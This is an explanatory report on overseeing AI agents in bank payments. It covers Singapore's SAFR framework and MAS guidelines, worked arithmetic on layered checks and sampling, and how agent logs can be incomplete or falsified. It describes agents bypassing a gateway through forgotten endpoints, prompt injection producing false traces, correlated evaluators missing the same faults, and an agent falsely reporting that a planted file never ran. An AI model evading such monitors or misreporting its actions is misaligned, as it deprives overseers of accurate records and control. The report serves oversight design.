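According to the white paper, escalation today often means "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. SAFR is meant to replace this with a structured handover. If the agent proposes a €14,000 payment, the envelope can show the reviewer the proposed action, the reason and the evidence in a standard format, and the log can record the decision. This is an improvement on an email with a link to the agent's log.

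The reviewer still depends on the agent for much of the evidence. The white paper acknowledges that prompt injection could cause the agent to declare a false but internally consistent trace. The reviewer would then read that an invoice matched a purchase order. Boksic proposes comparing the trace with a separate record of the traffic between programs. Treblle sells such records, but the advice is sound whoever supplies them. If the trace lists a purchase order the agent retrieved, the database's own records should include the request.

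The bank also has to make sure the payment it sends is the one the reviewer approved. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* describes finance chiefs who tie each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account, and keep the approval step outside the agent. Otherwise an agent could get approval to pay one account and then pay another.

Reviewers may approve whatever they receive, even when they have good evidence. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard way for a bank to state and test what one of its agents can reliably do. In their scheme, the bank's claim about how independently the agent works fails if the approval logs show that reviewers approve reflexively. Someone would have to run this test, but SAFR's log would hold much of the evidence for it.

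### Native integration and gateways

A bank can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. With native integration, the agent itself produces a governance record before each proposed action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the calls that an existing agent sends to other systems.

Native integration makes it easier to include the agent's reasons, because the developers can have it record them as it works. But the developers have to change the agent, which may be impossible if the bank bought it from a vendor. The record is also the agent's own account of what it did, so the problem of false traces is most serious with this method.

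A gateway suits agents that already exist or that the bank can't alter. It works from the actual request, including the amount and account number, so the agent cannot describe one payment and send another. However, a request to pay €8,400 doesn't include the reasons for the payment. Unless the gateway gathers the reasons and evidence from elsewhere, the reviewer will receive less information.

A gateway also checks only the traffic that passes through it. In Treblle's data, 17% of the endpoints it tracked (the addresses at which programs accept requests) were live and reachable but received no legitimate traffic. An agent that found a forgotten endpoint leading to the payment system might bypass the gateway. A bank could use native integration to get the agent's reasons and a gateway to verify the action, but it would then have two systems to maintain.

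### The pilots

Fintech News Singapore lists examples of agent use from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) sorts the uses into three groups. In payments and treasury work, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments to make compliance reviews faster and more consistent. In client engagement, they produce insights about clients and draft materials within approved limits on content.

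Mastercard, Visa, Ant International and Circle are payments businesses, so they presumably tested the first use. OCBC and its private bank, Bank of Singapore, seem most likely to have tested the second, and the insurer Manulife the third. Payments are the hardest test of a design like SAFR because a mistaken payment takes effect immediately, whereas an employee usually has time to correct a compliance assessment or client letter that an agent has written.

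Neither Fintech News Singapore nor the law firms' summaries report any results from the pilots, such as how many actions the companies checked, what share went to a person, or how many errors got through. The pilots are therefore evidence that large companies could fit SAFR to their work, but they don't show what share of errors it catches.

Mastercard has also completed a live agent payment in Singapore with the banks DBS and UOB, according to FF News' *Mastercard Delivers its First Live Agentic Transaction in Singapore* (2026). The agent booked a ride using a Mastercard security system for agents. FF News does not describe the payment as a SAFR pilot, and one successful purchase can't show how often a checkpoint stops bad ones.

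Outsiders may be able to fill this gap. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* that MAS has released an open-source reference implementation, working code that anyone can study and adapt. A bank could run invented payments through it, as Sure recommends for CAGE-1, and count how many forbidden ones the engine allows. MAS also plans a sandbox in which banks will try agents in corporate treasury and payments.

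### A reference model and a set of supervisory expectations

SAFR is a reference model for companies to adapt and build into their own systems, and no bank has to use it. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and it does not anticipate what future guidance or expectations might contain.

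Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a commentary on the white paper, nevertheless advises companies to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR. It cites MAS's 2018 fairness and ethics principles and two later projects on AI risk, which all began as voluntary work with industry and now shape MAS's discussions with the companies it supervises. The prediction is plausible, but MAS has disclaimed it, and a bank with its own equivalent controls would have a good answer for an inspector.

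On 7 October 2026, MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. The draft already covered AI agents and listed human oversight among the controls that institutions were to apply in proportion to risk, according to MAS's consultation announcement (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management*, 2025). *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (The Business Times) reports that the final version takes the same approach and lists human oversight alongside testing, cybersecurity, monitoring and change management.

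The Guidelines first require boards and senior managers to oversee AI risk, and they hold the institution accountable even for AI that a third party built or runs. An institution that can't bring a vendor's AI within its risk appetite should consider limiting, suspending or replacing that AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that institutions need an inventory of their AI systems and the people accountable for each one, and that risk assessments should consider how much autonomy a system has. Basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stronger controls.

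Institutions have until 7 October 2027 to meet the expectations on governance, inventories and risk assessment, and until 7 October 2028 to meet those on controls and capabilities, which include human oversight. MAS will also consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance about agents. A bank that installs agents now may therefore run them for almost two years before the human-oversight expectations take effect.

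A bank following the Guidelines might use SAFR's escalation rules and log to show an inspector how people oversee its agents. But under the Guidelines, its controls should also match the risk, and a well-kept log of automatic approvals would not prove that the thresholds behind them were sensible. US banks have less direction on this point. Hsu and colleagues note that federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their April 2026 guidance on model risk.

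### Human judgement moves into the rules

Charltons Quantum compares SAFR's checkpoint to four-eyes approval, the banking practice of having a second person approve a transaction, but with the approval logic written as code. For most payments, people still exercise judgement under SAFR weeks or months beforehand, when they write the rules and set the thresholds.

The rules apply the same way at any hour, and the bank can test them before relying on them. But a mistake in a rule affects every payment the rule covers. If an employee mistakenly sets the threshold for human review at €100,000 instead of €10,000, payments between those amounts will skip review until somebody notices, and the log will record each one as compliant. Hsu and colleagues describe the same danger on platforms where staff build many agents from shared parts, because an over-broad permissions template would put the same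 fault in every agent at once. The bank therefore needs to control changes to the thresholds at least as carefully as it controls payments, and COSO's separation of settings from approval would apply here too.

Hsu and colleagues also distinguish enforcing an agent's permissions, which SAFR does, from having good evidence that the permissions are right. In a working draft, they propose a profile that would tie each agent's permissions to tests. The bank would first assert what the agent can reliably do, then test that claim in its own environment, and for greater assurance have an independent assessor repeat the tests. A new model or tool could invalidate the profile.

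### Actions that are permitted but wrong

PYMNTS argues that the biggest financial risk from an agent is that it does exactly what it is allowed to do. Fixed rules in any system can allow a harmful action, and SAFR does not remove this weakness. If the packaging supplier's €8,400 invoice is for boxes that never arrived, the payment still satisfies every rule in the table. An evaluator might notice something odd in the documents, but SAFR's structure does not show whether it would do so often enough to matter.

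The agent's own errors can be just as hard to catch. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that an agent may appear to succeed after losing key information or cutting corners, and that people find this harder to notice when the system runs smoothly. For instance, an agent that skipped a credit note would propose a payment that is too high but still within its mandate.

Some harm also comes from the combined effect of many permitted actions. An IMF note on agents in payments lists correlated behaviour as a risk. If agents at twenty banks respond to the same news by moving cash out of the same fund, each transfer may be within the agent's mandate, and a checkpoint at one bank has no information about transfers at the other nineteen.

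The observe outcome deals with some of these cases, but only after the payment has been made. In the table above, the bank sends a payment of more than twice the supplier's median and lists it for later review. If nobody reads the list, observing has the same effect as auto-executing. A bank may also be tempted to shorten its queue of escalated payments by changing a rule from escalate to observe, but this moves the checking to later reviewers, whose time is limited too.

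### Whether people could review every action

The designers answer these objections by arguing that there is no workable alternative. The white paper, in a passage that Akka quotes, calls traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible" because agents make so many decisions so quickly. This is plainly right for some uses. Hsu and colleagues give the example of software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, where a human reviewer would delay every customer at the till.

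The argument is weaker for slower work. Each week Stripe, the payments company, merges more than 1,300 code changes that agents wrote and people reviewed, according to Hsu and colleagues. About 1,500 DBS employees use agents to draft corporate credit assessments, so people remain in the process. Chia himself said in November 2026 that agent use was at an early stage. If a bank's agent proposes 60 supplier payments a day, a person can check each one, and the bank's reason for not doing so would be cost.

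Such a bank could begin by escalating every payment to a reviewer and recording what the engine would have decided. After a few months, it could count the payments that reviewers rejected but the engine would have sent. The count wouldn't include errors the reviewers also missed, but the bank would have some evidence for its thresholds before it let payments go out without human review.

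## The arithmetic of layered checks and partial review

A company that knows what share of bad actions each layer catches can estimate how many will get past all of them. The frameworks and pilots described so far don't give those rates, so the numbers in the main example below are illustrative. The arithmetic still shows which rates matter most and how little a company can learn about them by reading a small part of its logs.

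### Three layers and 10,000 payments

Suppose the wholesaler's bank runs accounts agents for many customers that together propose 10,000 payments a day, of which 50 (0.5%) are bad. The guardrail blocks 60% of the bad payments, leaving 20. The model-based evaluator flags 70% of those, so 14 go to a human reviewer and 6 go out without human review. The reviewer rejects 80% of the 14, or 11.2 a day on average, and approves the other 2.8. In total, 8.8 bad payments a day get through.

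More generally, let N be the number of actions and p the share that is bad. Let g be the guardrail's catch rate, e the evaluator's catch rate on what the guardrail missed, and h the reviewer's catch rate on what the evaluator escalates. The number of bad actions that get through is:

N × p × (1 − g) × (1 − e × h)

The formula multiplies e by h because a reviewer can reject only what the evaluator escalates. In this example, even a perfect reviewer would leave 6 bad payments a day. Raising the evaluator's catch rate from 70% to 90% would help slightly more, leaving 5.6.

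The evaluator also raises false alarms. If the guardrail blocks none of the 9,950 good payments and the evaluator flags 2% of them, that adds 199 cases to the queue. The reviewer then has 213 cases a day, of which 14, or about one in 15, are bad. At three minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 10.7 hours.

### Layers that miss the same things

The evaluator's catch rate in the formula applies only to payments that the guardrail has missed, but a vendor may have measured the rate on all bad payments. Suppose the vendor tests the evaluator alone on all 50 bad payments and it catches 35, or 70%. If 29 of those are among the 30 that the guardrail blocks, the evaluator catches only 6 of the remaining 20. Its catch rate in the bank's system is then 30%, although the vendor's figure is correct.

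| Daily result | Evaluator catches 70% of what the guardrail missed | Evaluator catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad payments the guardrail blocks | 30 | 30 |
| Bad payments the evaluator misses | 6 | 14 |
| Bad payments the reviewer approves | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Bad payments that get through | 8.8 | 15.2 |
| Cases in the reviewer's queue | 213 | 205 |
| Review time at three minutes a case | 10.7 hours | 10.3 hours |

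The number of bad payments that get through rises by almost three-quarters, but the queue shrinks by only eight cases. A queue of this size would typically vary by about 14 cases from day to day by chance, so the bank would be unlikely to notice the drop. The reviewer's record improves because fewer bad payments reach the queue, so the reviewer approves fewer of them.

Adding evaluators helps less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. When the errors of k evaluators have an average correlation of c, they provide about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1) × c) independent evaluators. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, making them worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were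 wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

Buying the second evaluator from another company may not stop it from repeating the first one's mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the two tended to make mistakes on the same cases, so running one after the other helped little.

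An evaluator can also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an evaluator marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer, which especially inflates the scores of models from its own provider or family. These experiments mostly used test questions and grading tasks. They are good evidence against assuming that an evaluator's errors are independent of the agent's, but a bank can't use them to estimate how far its own evaluator's catch rate will fall.

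It may help more to give the evaluator different information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The annotating model judged that an independent evaluator reading this evidence could have reached the fault in 74% of runs, compared with 33% for human review and 32% for runtime rules. But nobody reran the agents with these controls in place, so the percentages measure how often each control could have reached the fault, and actual catch rates would be lower if the controls missed some of those faults. The bank should therefore give the original documents to the evaluator as well as to a human reviewer.

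### More cases than the reviewers have time for

The bank needs 10.7 hours of review a day. If it employs one reviewer who can work on the queue for seven hours, that person can finish 140 cases at three minutes each. The other 73 have to wait, and the backlog grows by another 73 the next day.

If the bank lets the unreviewed payments go out, about 12.6 bad payments a day get through instead of 8.8. If it refuses them by default, as Singapore's framework advises, it stops the bad ones but also about 68 good payments a day. The reviewer could instead finish the queue by spending just under two minutes on each case. But *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can fall when approval requests are too frequent or reviewers are short of time. If the catch rate fell to 50%, 13 bad payments a day would get through.

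With too few reviewers, a more sensitive evaluator can let more bad payments through. Suppose the bank adjusts the evaluator to catch 90% of the bad payments it sees, but it then wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. With enough reviewers, the number of bad payments that get through falls to 5.6, but the queue grows to about 516 cases and takes almost 26 hours to review. One reviewer would still finish only 140 cases. If that person took cases in random order and the bank released the rest unreviewed, about 16 bad payments would get through. Sorting the queue by amount or by the evaluator's score would help if it put bad payments near the top.

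The bank can also make waiting for approval less disruptive. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that tracks which actions depend on one another, so that an agent can continue with unrelated work while a person considers one action. This reduces the pressure to approve quickly, but not the number of cases. The paper also cites a warning that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that no person in that position could realistically prevent. In the example, 6 of the 8.8 bad payments never reach the reviewer.

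### What a random sample can find

Someone can find those six only by reading payments that no layer flagged. The guardrail blocks 30 payments and the evaluator escalates 213, so 9,757 go out without human review. The share of bad payments among them, r, is about 0.06%.

If a person reads n records at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad record is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

For 100 records, this is about 6%. But a reader who catches 80% of bad records will miss some of those in the sample, so r in the formula must be multiplied by the catch rate, h. This lowers the chance of finding one of the six bad payments to about 5%. Reading the 100 records takes five hours, about half as long as clearing the whole escalation queue.

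Over 20 working days, about 120 bad payments go out unflagged, and the reader has a 37% chance of finding none of them.

A company that finds no faults in n random records can say with 95% confidence that the true fault rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". If the true rate is r, the chance of drawing n clean records is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. For 100 clean records, the limit is 3%, which would allow almost 300 bad payments a day. For a clean month of 2,000 records, it is 0.15%, or about 15 a day. If the reader catches only a share h of the faults, the limit rises to 3/(n × h), which is about 18 a day for a reader who misses one in five. A clean month therefore could not rule out the 14 a day that the weaker evaluator in the table misses.

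The bank needs to know its readers' catch rate to make this allowance. It can estimate the rate by having two people read the same records separately. In a test of a food-ordering agent reported in *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), one annotator found defects in 15 of 80 conversations and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. If the first annotator's findings were all correct, the second caught 8 of those 15, or 53%. This estimate is too high if both people tend to miss the same faults, because it leaves out the faults that neither found.

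A sample can be more efficient if the bank first divides the payments into groups. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's answers by the model's confidence in them. The confidence figures were often wrong, but the method still worked because they sampled at random within each group and weighted the groups by size. In simulated audits of a model that was right 80.5% of the time, an estimate from 200 labels had a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, compared with about 4.6 points when they took equal numbers from every group.

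That is good precision when one answer in five is wrong, but the bank is looking for six bad payments among almost 10,000. It could focus on payments that scored close to the evaluator's threshold. If three of the six were among the 5% of payments with the most suspicious scores, reading 100 of those would find at least one about 42% of the time. The bank would still need to read some of the others, because the remaining three bad payments have normal scores.

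### Estimating the fault rate from the evaluator's flags

The evaluator reads everything the guardrail lets through, so a company might prefer to estimate the fault rate from its flags. The share of actions it flags is not the fault rate, since some flags are false alarms and some faults get no flag. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978. If the evaluator flags a share F of all actions, catches a share e of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share a of the good ones, the true fault rate is:

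r = (F − a) / (e − a)

In the example, the evaluator reads 9,970 payments and flags 213, or 2.136%. Subtracting the 2% false alarm rate and dividing by the 68-percentage-point difference between the catch rate and the false alarm rate gives 0.2%, which corresponds to the 20 bad payments that the guardrail missed.

The company has to measure e and a on a calibration set, a set of cases that people have labelled as good or bad. The share of bad cases in this set need not match the share in live traffic, so the bank can collect extra examples of fraud. But Lee and colleagues assume that the evaluator judges each kind of case the same way in the calibration set as in live traffic. They also supply a confidence interval that reflects the size of the calibration set. For one evaluator in their paper, about 200 labelled cases narrow the interval to 10 percentage points. That may be narrow enough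 to compare two chatbots, but it is too wide to be useful for a fault rate of 0.2%.

When faults are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate greatly changes the estimate. If the bank measures the rate as 1.9% instead of 2%, the formula gives 35 bad payments instead of 20. If the bank measures 2.2%, the formula gives a negative number. To know the rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, the bank would need about 75,000 correctly labelled good payments.

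In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for a film catalogue were negative because one of the error rates was estimated from only three labelled cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when an evaluator barely separates good cases from bad ones, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

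The formula cannot correct for an evaluator that flags nothing, because when F is zero, the estimated fault rate is zero or less, whatever the evaluator's catch rate. In another batch of tests by Zhang and colleagues, the automated gate passed all 100 conversations with the ordering agent, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects.

A shared blind spot can also mislead the bank. Suppose the evaluator's catch rate has fallen to 30%, but the bank still uses the old figure of 70%. The evaluator now flags 205 payments, and the formula gives about 8 bad payments instead of 20. The agents appear to have improved because the evaluator has become worse.

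Someone has to label the cases used to calibrate an evaluator, and that person could check a random sample of payments instead. Choi and colleagues worked out when calibration would need fewer human labels than a random audit of the same precision. On a text benchmark, it did for only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with an evaluator, and on a benchmark with images it did for none. One evaluator agreed with the right answer 84% of the time but would have needed four times as many labels as a random audit. With the bank's numbers, their formula gives about 21 times as many, even if running the evaluator costs nothing. The evaluator is still worth having because it sends 14 bad payments a day to a person, but it isn't a good way to measure how many it missed.

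### Wrong labels

The correction also treats the human labels as correct. Suppose reviewers label all 9,970 payments and recognise every bad one, but wrongly mark 1% of the good ones as bad. The payments they label bad then include 20 bad ones and about 100 good ones. If the evaluator flags 14 of those bad payments and perhaps 2 of those good ones, its catch rate appears to be 13% (16 of 120) instead of 70% (14 of 20).

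Mistakes in the other direction can make an evaluator look perfect. If the reviewers overlook the same six bad payments that the evaluator missed, they find only the 14 that it flagged, and its measured catch rate is 100%. The corrected estimate is then 14 bad payments a day, which omits the other six.

In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated label errors that were unrelated to a classifier's mistakes and label errors that were strongly related to them. The unrelated errors usually made the classifier look worse than it was, while the related ones made it look better. The size of the effect also depended on how common positive cases were. By the same method, if 10% of cases are positive and 10% of labels are wrong for unrelated reasons, a classifier that catches 80% of positive cases appears to catch only 50%.

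Reviewers are especially likely to repeat the evaluator's mistakes when they see its verdict before they decide. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls labels towards it. The bank should hide the verdict from whoever labels the calibration set. It should also have a second person label some of the cases, although two people working from the same incomplete log may still make the same mistake.

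### The argument from requisite variety

So far, the problem has been too many payments, too few hours and too few labels. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) argues more generally that people cannot oversee agents without a great deal of technical help. CASE is a scheme for governing a company's agents that draws on four disciplines: control theory for single agents, complex adaptive systems for groups of agents, supervisory cybernetics for the people who oversee them, and engineering operations for large fleets.

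The argument rests on the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. "Variety" is the number of different states or responses something can have. A regulator can keep a system within bounds only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances it faces. A reviewer who can only approve, reject or ask a question can't correct all of 12 kinds of fault that each need their own remedy.

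Telukunta and colleagues argue that the variety of agents' behaviour grows very quickly as a company adds agents, tools and autonomy, while a person's capacity stays the same. They conclude that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". Their first inequality, written in terms of information, requires the overseer's variety to be at least as great as the information that the overseer's responses carry about the agents' behaviour. Every overseer meets this condition, even one who approves every request unread, so the inequality can't separate good oversight from bad and does not establish their conclusion.

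The argument therefore depends on a second inequality:

human variety × G ≥ agent variety

Here G is the gain from technical help such as automated triage, summaries and escalation. The condition must hold at peak load as well as on average. If the bank's agents propose 20,000 payments on the last day of the month, the queue doubles to 426 cases and takes more than 21 hours to review. Telukunta and colleagues would treat any shortfall as a reason not to deploy the agents. They add that easier deployment makes the problem worse, because each new agent may interact with all the existing ones. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and twenty form 190.

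This is a sensible way to plan staffing, but the inequality is hard to test. CASE gives no unit for variety and acknowledges that agents' behavioural variety is hard to estimate precisely in production. Any useful measure of G would have to include the catch rate. If a company measured G only by how much the automated layers reduce the number of cases, the evaluator with the 70% catch rate would have a gain of 47, since it turns 10,000 payments into 213 cases, and the evaluator with the 30% catch rate would have a gain of 49. The worse evaluator would score higher because it escalates less, and one that escalated nothing would have an unlimited gain.

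The studies in the CASE paper don't settle the matter either, because none of them measured the variety of the agents or the overseers, or tested whether oversight failed when the inequality did not hold. Language models coded 62 documented agent failures, an author resolved disagreements, and 82% of the failures were classed as involving more than one of the four areas. None of 35 publicly described deployments showed any control over interactions between agents, and the paper uses the rule of three to put the true share with such controls below 8.6%. But those deployments were not a random sample, and the study counted a control as absent if the company had published no evidence of it.

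*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the more modest claim that a company whose only oversight is a single audit checks its agents once, while they go on producing new behaviour. The paper calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof" of Ashby's law. It implies that a company should keep checking its agents after launch, which is easier to accept than a mathematical limit on human oversight.

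### Governing rules and samples

One reply to the CASE argument is that people don't have to respond to each action. They can write rules for whole classes of actions, read samples to find where the rules fail, and improve them. A €10,000 cap stops every larger payment, however the agent arrived at the amount. Ashby's law concerns disturbances that need different responses, so a thousand different mistakes with the same remedy add little to the variety a person must handle.

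Telukunta and colleagues accept much of this. At the highest level of their scheme, "humans govern envelopes, not instances", where an envelope is the set of limits within which an agent may act. They would keep advance approval for high-consequence actions. The example supports the rest of their argument, which is that somebody has to build and measure the systems that let a few people govern many actions.

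The reply works well for faults that recur. Suppose three of the six payments that slip past the evaluator each day use the same trick, such as a supplier name that differs by one letter from a real one. A person who reads 100 random records a day will find an example after about 41 working days on average. By then about 120 such payments have gone out, but a new rule can stop the rest. Most of the benefit of finding the bad payment comes from that rule.

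Sampling works badly for rare faults. If a type of error happens once a month, each occurrence has less than a 1% chance of being sampled and recognised, so the bank would take about ten years on average to find one. That delay may be acceptable for a €50 overpayment, but not for an error that could empty a customer's account. Like Singapore's framework, *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls for intervention before irreversible actions, and adds that a company may need live, continuous oversight as well as later review. The bank could, for instance, require advance approval for payments to new accounts above a low threshold, and leave routine payments to rules and sampling.

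*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) objects that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that testing before launch can't cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. It concludes that people need to supervise agents while the agents work. This is a good reason to sample whole traces instead of final results, but reviewers wouldn't have enough hours to supervise 10,000 payments live either. The objection is strongest for a small number of long, consequential tasks, where a person can follow the work and intervene.

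Rules and samples also depend on what the system records. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that people can regulate a condition only if they can measure it from the record and a decision rule links the measurement to an intervention. If the agent misreads €12,000 as €1,200 and the log keeps only the extracted amount, even a careful reader may find nothing wrong with the entry.

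## What agent logs record and what they leave out

The harness, the program that carries out a language model's tool calls, usually saves the log, since the model does not save its own. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and the other three kept only a log that the harness itself wrote. Anyone who later investigates a payment therefore starts from a record written by a single program.

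### The parts of a trace

A full trace of one task by the wholesaler's accounts agent might contain the following.

| Part | Example | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Supplier's email, invoice, standing instructions | Supplier and deployer |
| Tool calls | A search of past payments | Language model |
| Tool results | The payments found | Payment system |
| Permissions used | Authority to pay known suppliers up to €10,000 | System that grants permissions |
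| Written reasoning | Why the invoice seems to match an order | Language model |
| Approvals | Reviewer's name, decision and time | Human reviewer, through an approval screen |
| Summary | A closing message about what the agent did | Language model |

The sources in the last column differ a lot in reliability, but the harness typically copies all of them into the same file. A tool result in the log is the harness's copy of what the payment system returned.

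*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that compliance guidance calls for in each log entry: the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data used, the operation, the result of the policy check and a timestamp. The guidance also calls for software to create each entry when the event happens, rather than reconstruct it after the task.

### A trace with no false entries

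Here is an invented trace from the accounts department.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Email from the packaging supplier with invoice INV-2207 for €8,400, order 5518 |
| 2 | Order 5518: two deliveries at €8,400 each, one already invoiced |
| 3 | Search of past payments for "INV-2207": no results |
| 4 | Reasoning: "No past payment under INV-2207. Amount matches the uninvoiced half of the order." |
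| 5 | Guardrail: account on file, amount below €10,000, invoice number not used before; passed |
| 6 | Payment system: €8,400 sent, receipt P-90311 |
| 7 | Summary: "Paid INV-2207 against order 5518. No duplicate found." |

The wholesaler has paid this invoice twice. In May the supplier sent it as plain 2207, for the first delivery. The supplier then installed new billing software, which put "INV-" in front of every number and resent some old invoices. The second delivery hasn't arrived yet.

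Every entry in the log is accurate. The search returned nothing because the earlier payment is under a different number. To find the mistake, a reader would have to suspect that the number had changed and then search the payment system for 2207. The log has no entry for a check the agent should have made but didn't.

### How a hash chain reveals later changes

Somebody could also alter the log afterwards, perhaps to hide the double payment. To prevent this, many designs use an append-only log, where software can add entries but can't change or delete them, and link the entries with hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from data with a standard formula, and changing even one digit of the data produces a completely different hash.

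*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, links log entries in a chain by giving each new entry the next sequence number and a copy of the previous entry's hash. The software then calculates the new entry's own hash from the previous hash, the sequence number and the contents. To verify the log, a program repeats the calculations from the first entry and reports the first entry whose hash doesn't match.

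Suppose entry 6 in the trace has the hash 7be0 (real hashes are much longer), and entry 7 contains a copy of it. If someone changes the €8,400 in entry 6 to €4,800, the program calculates a different hash, say 19f3, and reports a mismatch. If the person also replaces the stored hash with 19f3, the program reports a mismatch at entry 7 instead, because entry 7 still contains 7be0. Deleting entry 6 would leave a gap in the numbering.

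A person with full control of the log could change an entry and recalculate every later one, and the chain would still verify. *aiAuthZ* therefore recommends regularly copying the newest hash to storage outside the system, so that a complete rewrite would produce a hash that doesn't match the copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise says that with any append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the company if it runs both the agent and the log.

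*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs by how well they are protected, from unprotected through append-only and hash-chained to digitally signed. It found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

### Unaltered, complete and true

A valid chain shows that the entries haven't changed since the software wrote them (integrity), but not that every event has an entry (completeness). If the harness doesn't record an action, the next recorded action takes the next number, leaving no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system, lists completeness as a non-goal.

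A valid hash chain also does not show that the log entries are true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records can be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues examined 28 runs of the unmodified software with one vendor's model and found that 19 had logs that looked complete but were missing calls, for this reason or one other.

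*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better signatures or hashes cannot reveal an action missing from an agent's log. Suppose a log contains two emails, both approved by a person. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval that the log omits. The log, including its signatures and hashes, is identical in both cases, so reading the log alone cannot establish that a person approved every email. The proof assumes that the agent, or the team running it, can leave an action out. A company can solve the problem only with a record that neither the agent nor that team writes.

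### Receipts from the systems the agent acted on

When the accounts agent pays a supplier, the bank keeps its own record of the amount, account and time. Zhao recommends comparing such a record with the agent's log in both directions. This can reveal actions missing from the log and logged actions that may never have happened.

Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server records approvals and a mail gateway records deliveries. For one email, all three records show the same recipient and attachment. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server has no approval for that email. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. Proving the claim takes much more work because an auditor has to match every delivery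 at the gateway to an approval.

The same firm's signed log also passes verification, but it lists three emails and the gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The auditor can't tell unless the gateway also records which program or person was using the account.

Dai and colleagues tested whether alterations to a coding agent's harness records could be found by comparing them with records made outside the harness. The outside records covered the messages to and from the model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. The researchers then altered copies of the harness's records. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a similar test, the best reader given only the harness's records noticed about half of the alterations. The tasks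 lasted at most seven minutes, so the results are weaker evidence about an agent that works all day.

An outside record that covers only messages can miss a falsified result. In 11 runs, a modified harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The record of messages contained the same false result, but the record of processes showed the failure every time because the operating system had stored the test's failure code.

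Agents' own accounts can be wrong about something as basic as whether a program ran. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where a planted file could run in place of a legitimate software component. One agent reported that the file had never run, although independent records showed that it had run 19 times. In most trials where the file ran, the final report did not mention the security problem.

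*The Agent is the Easy Part* (Tang, Grimond and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on bank agents by the consultancy BCG and the Thai financial group SCBX, gives a simple rule: "No system receipt means no confirmed action." For example, an agent shouldn't tell a customer that a payment plan is in place until the bank's main system has accepted it.

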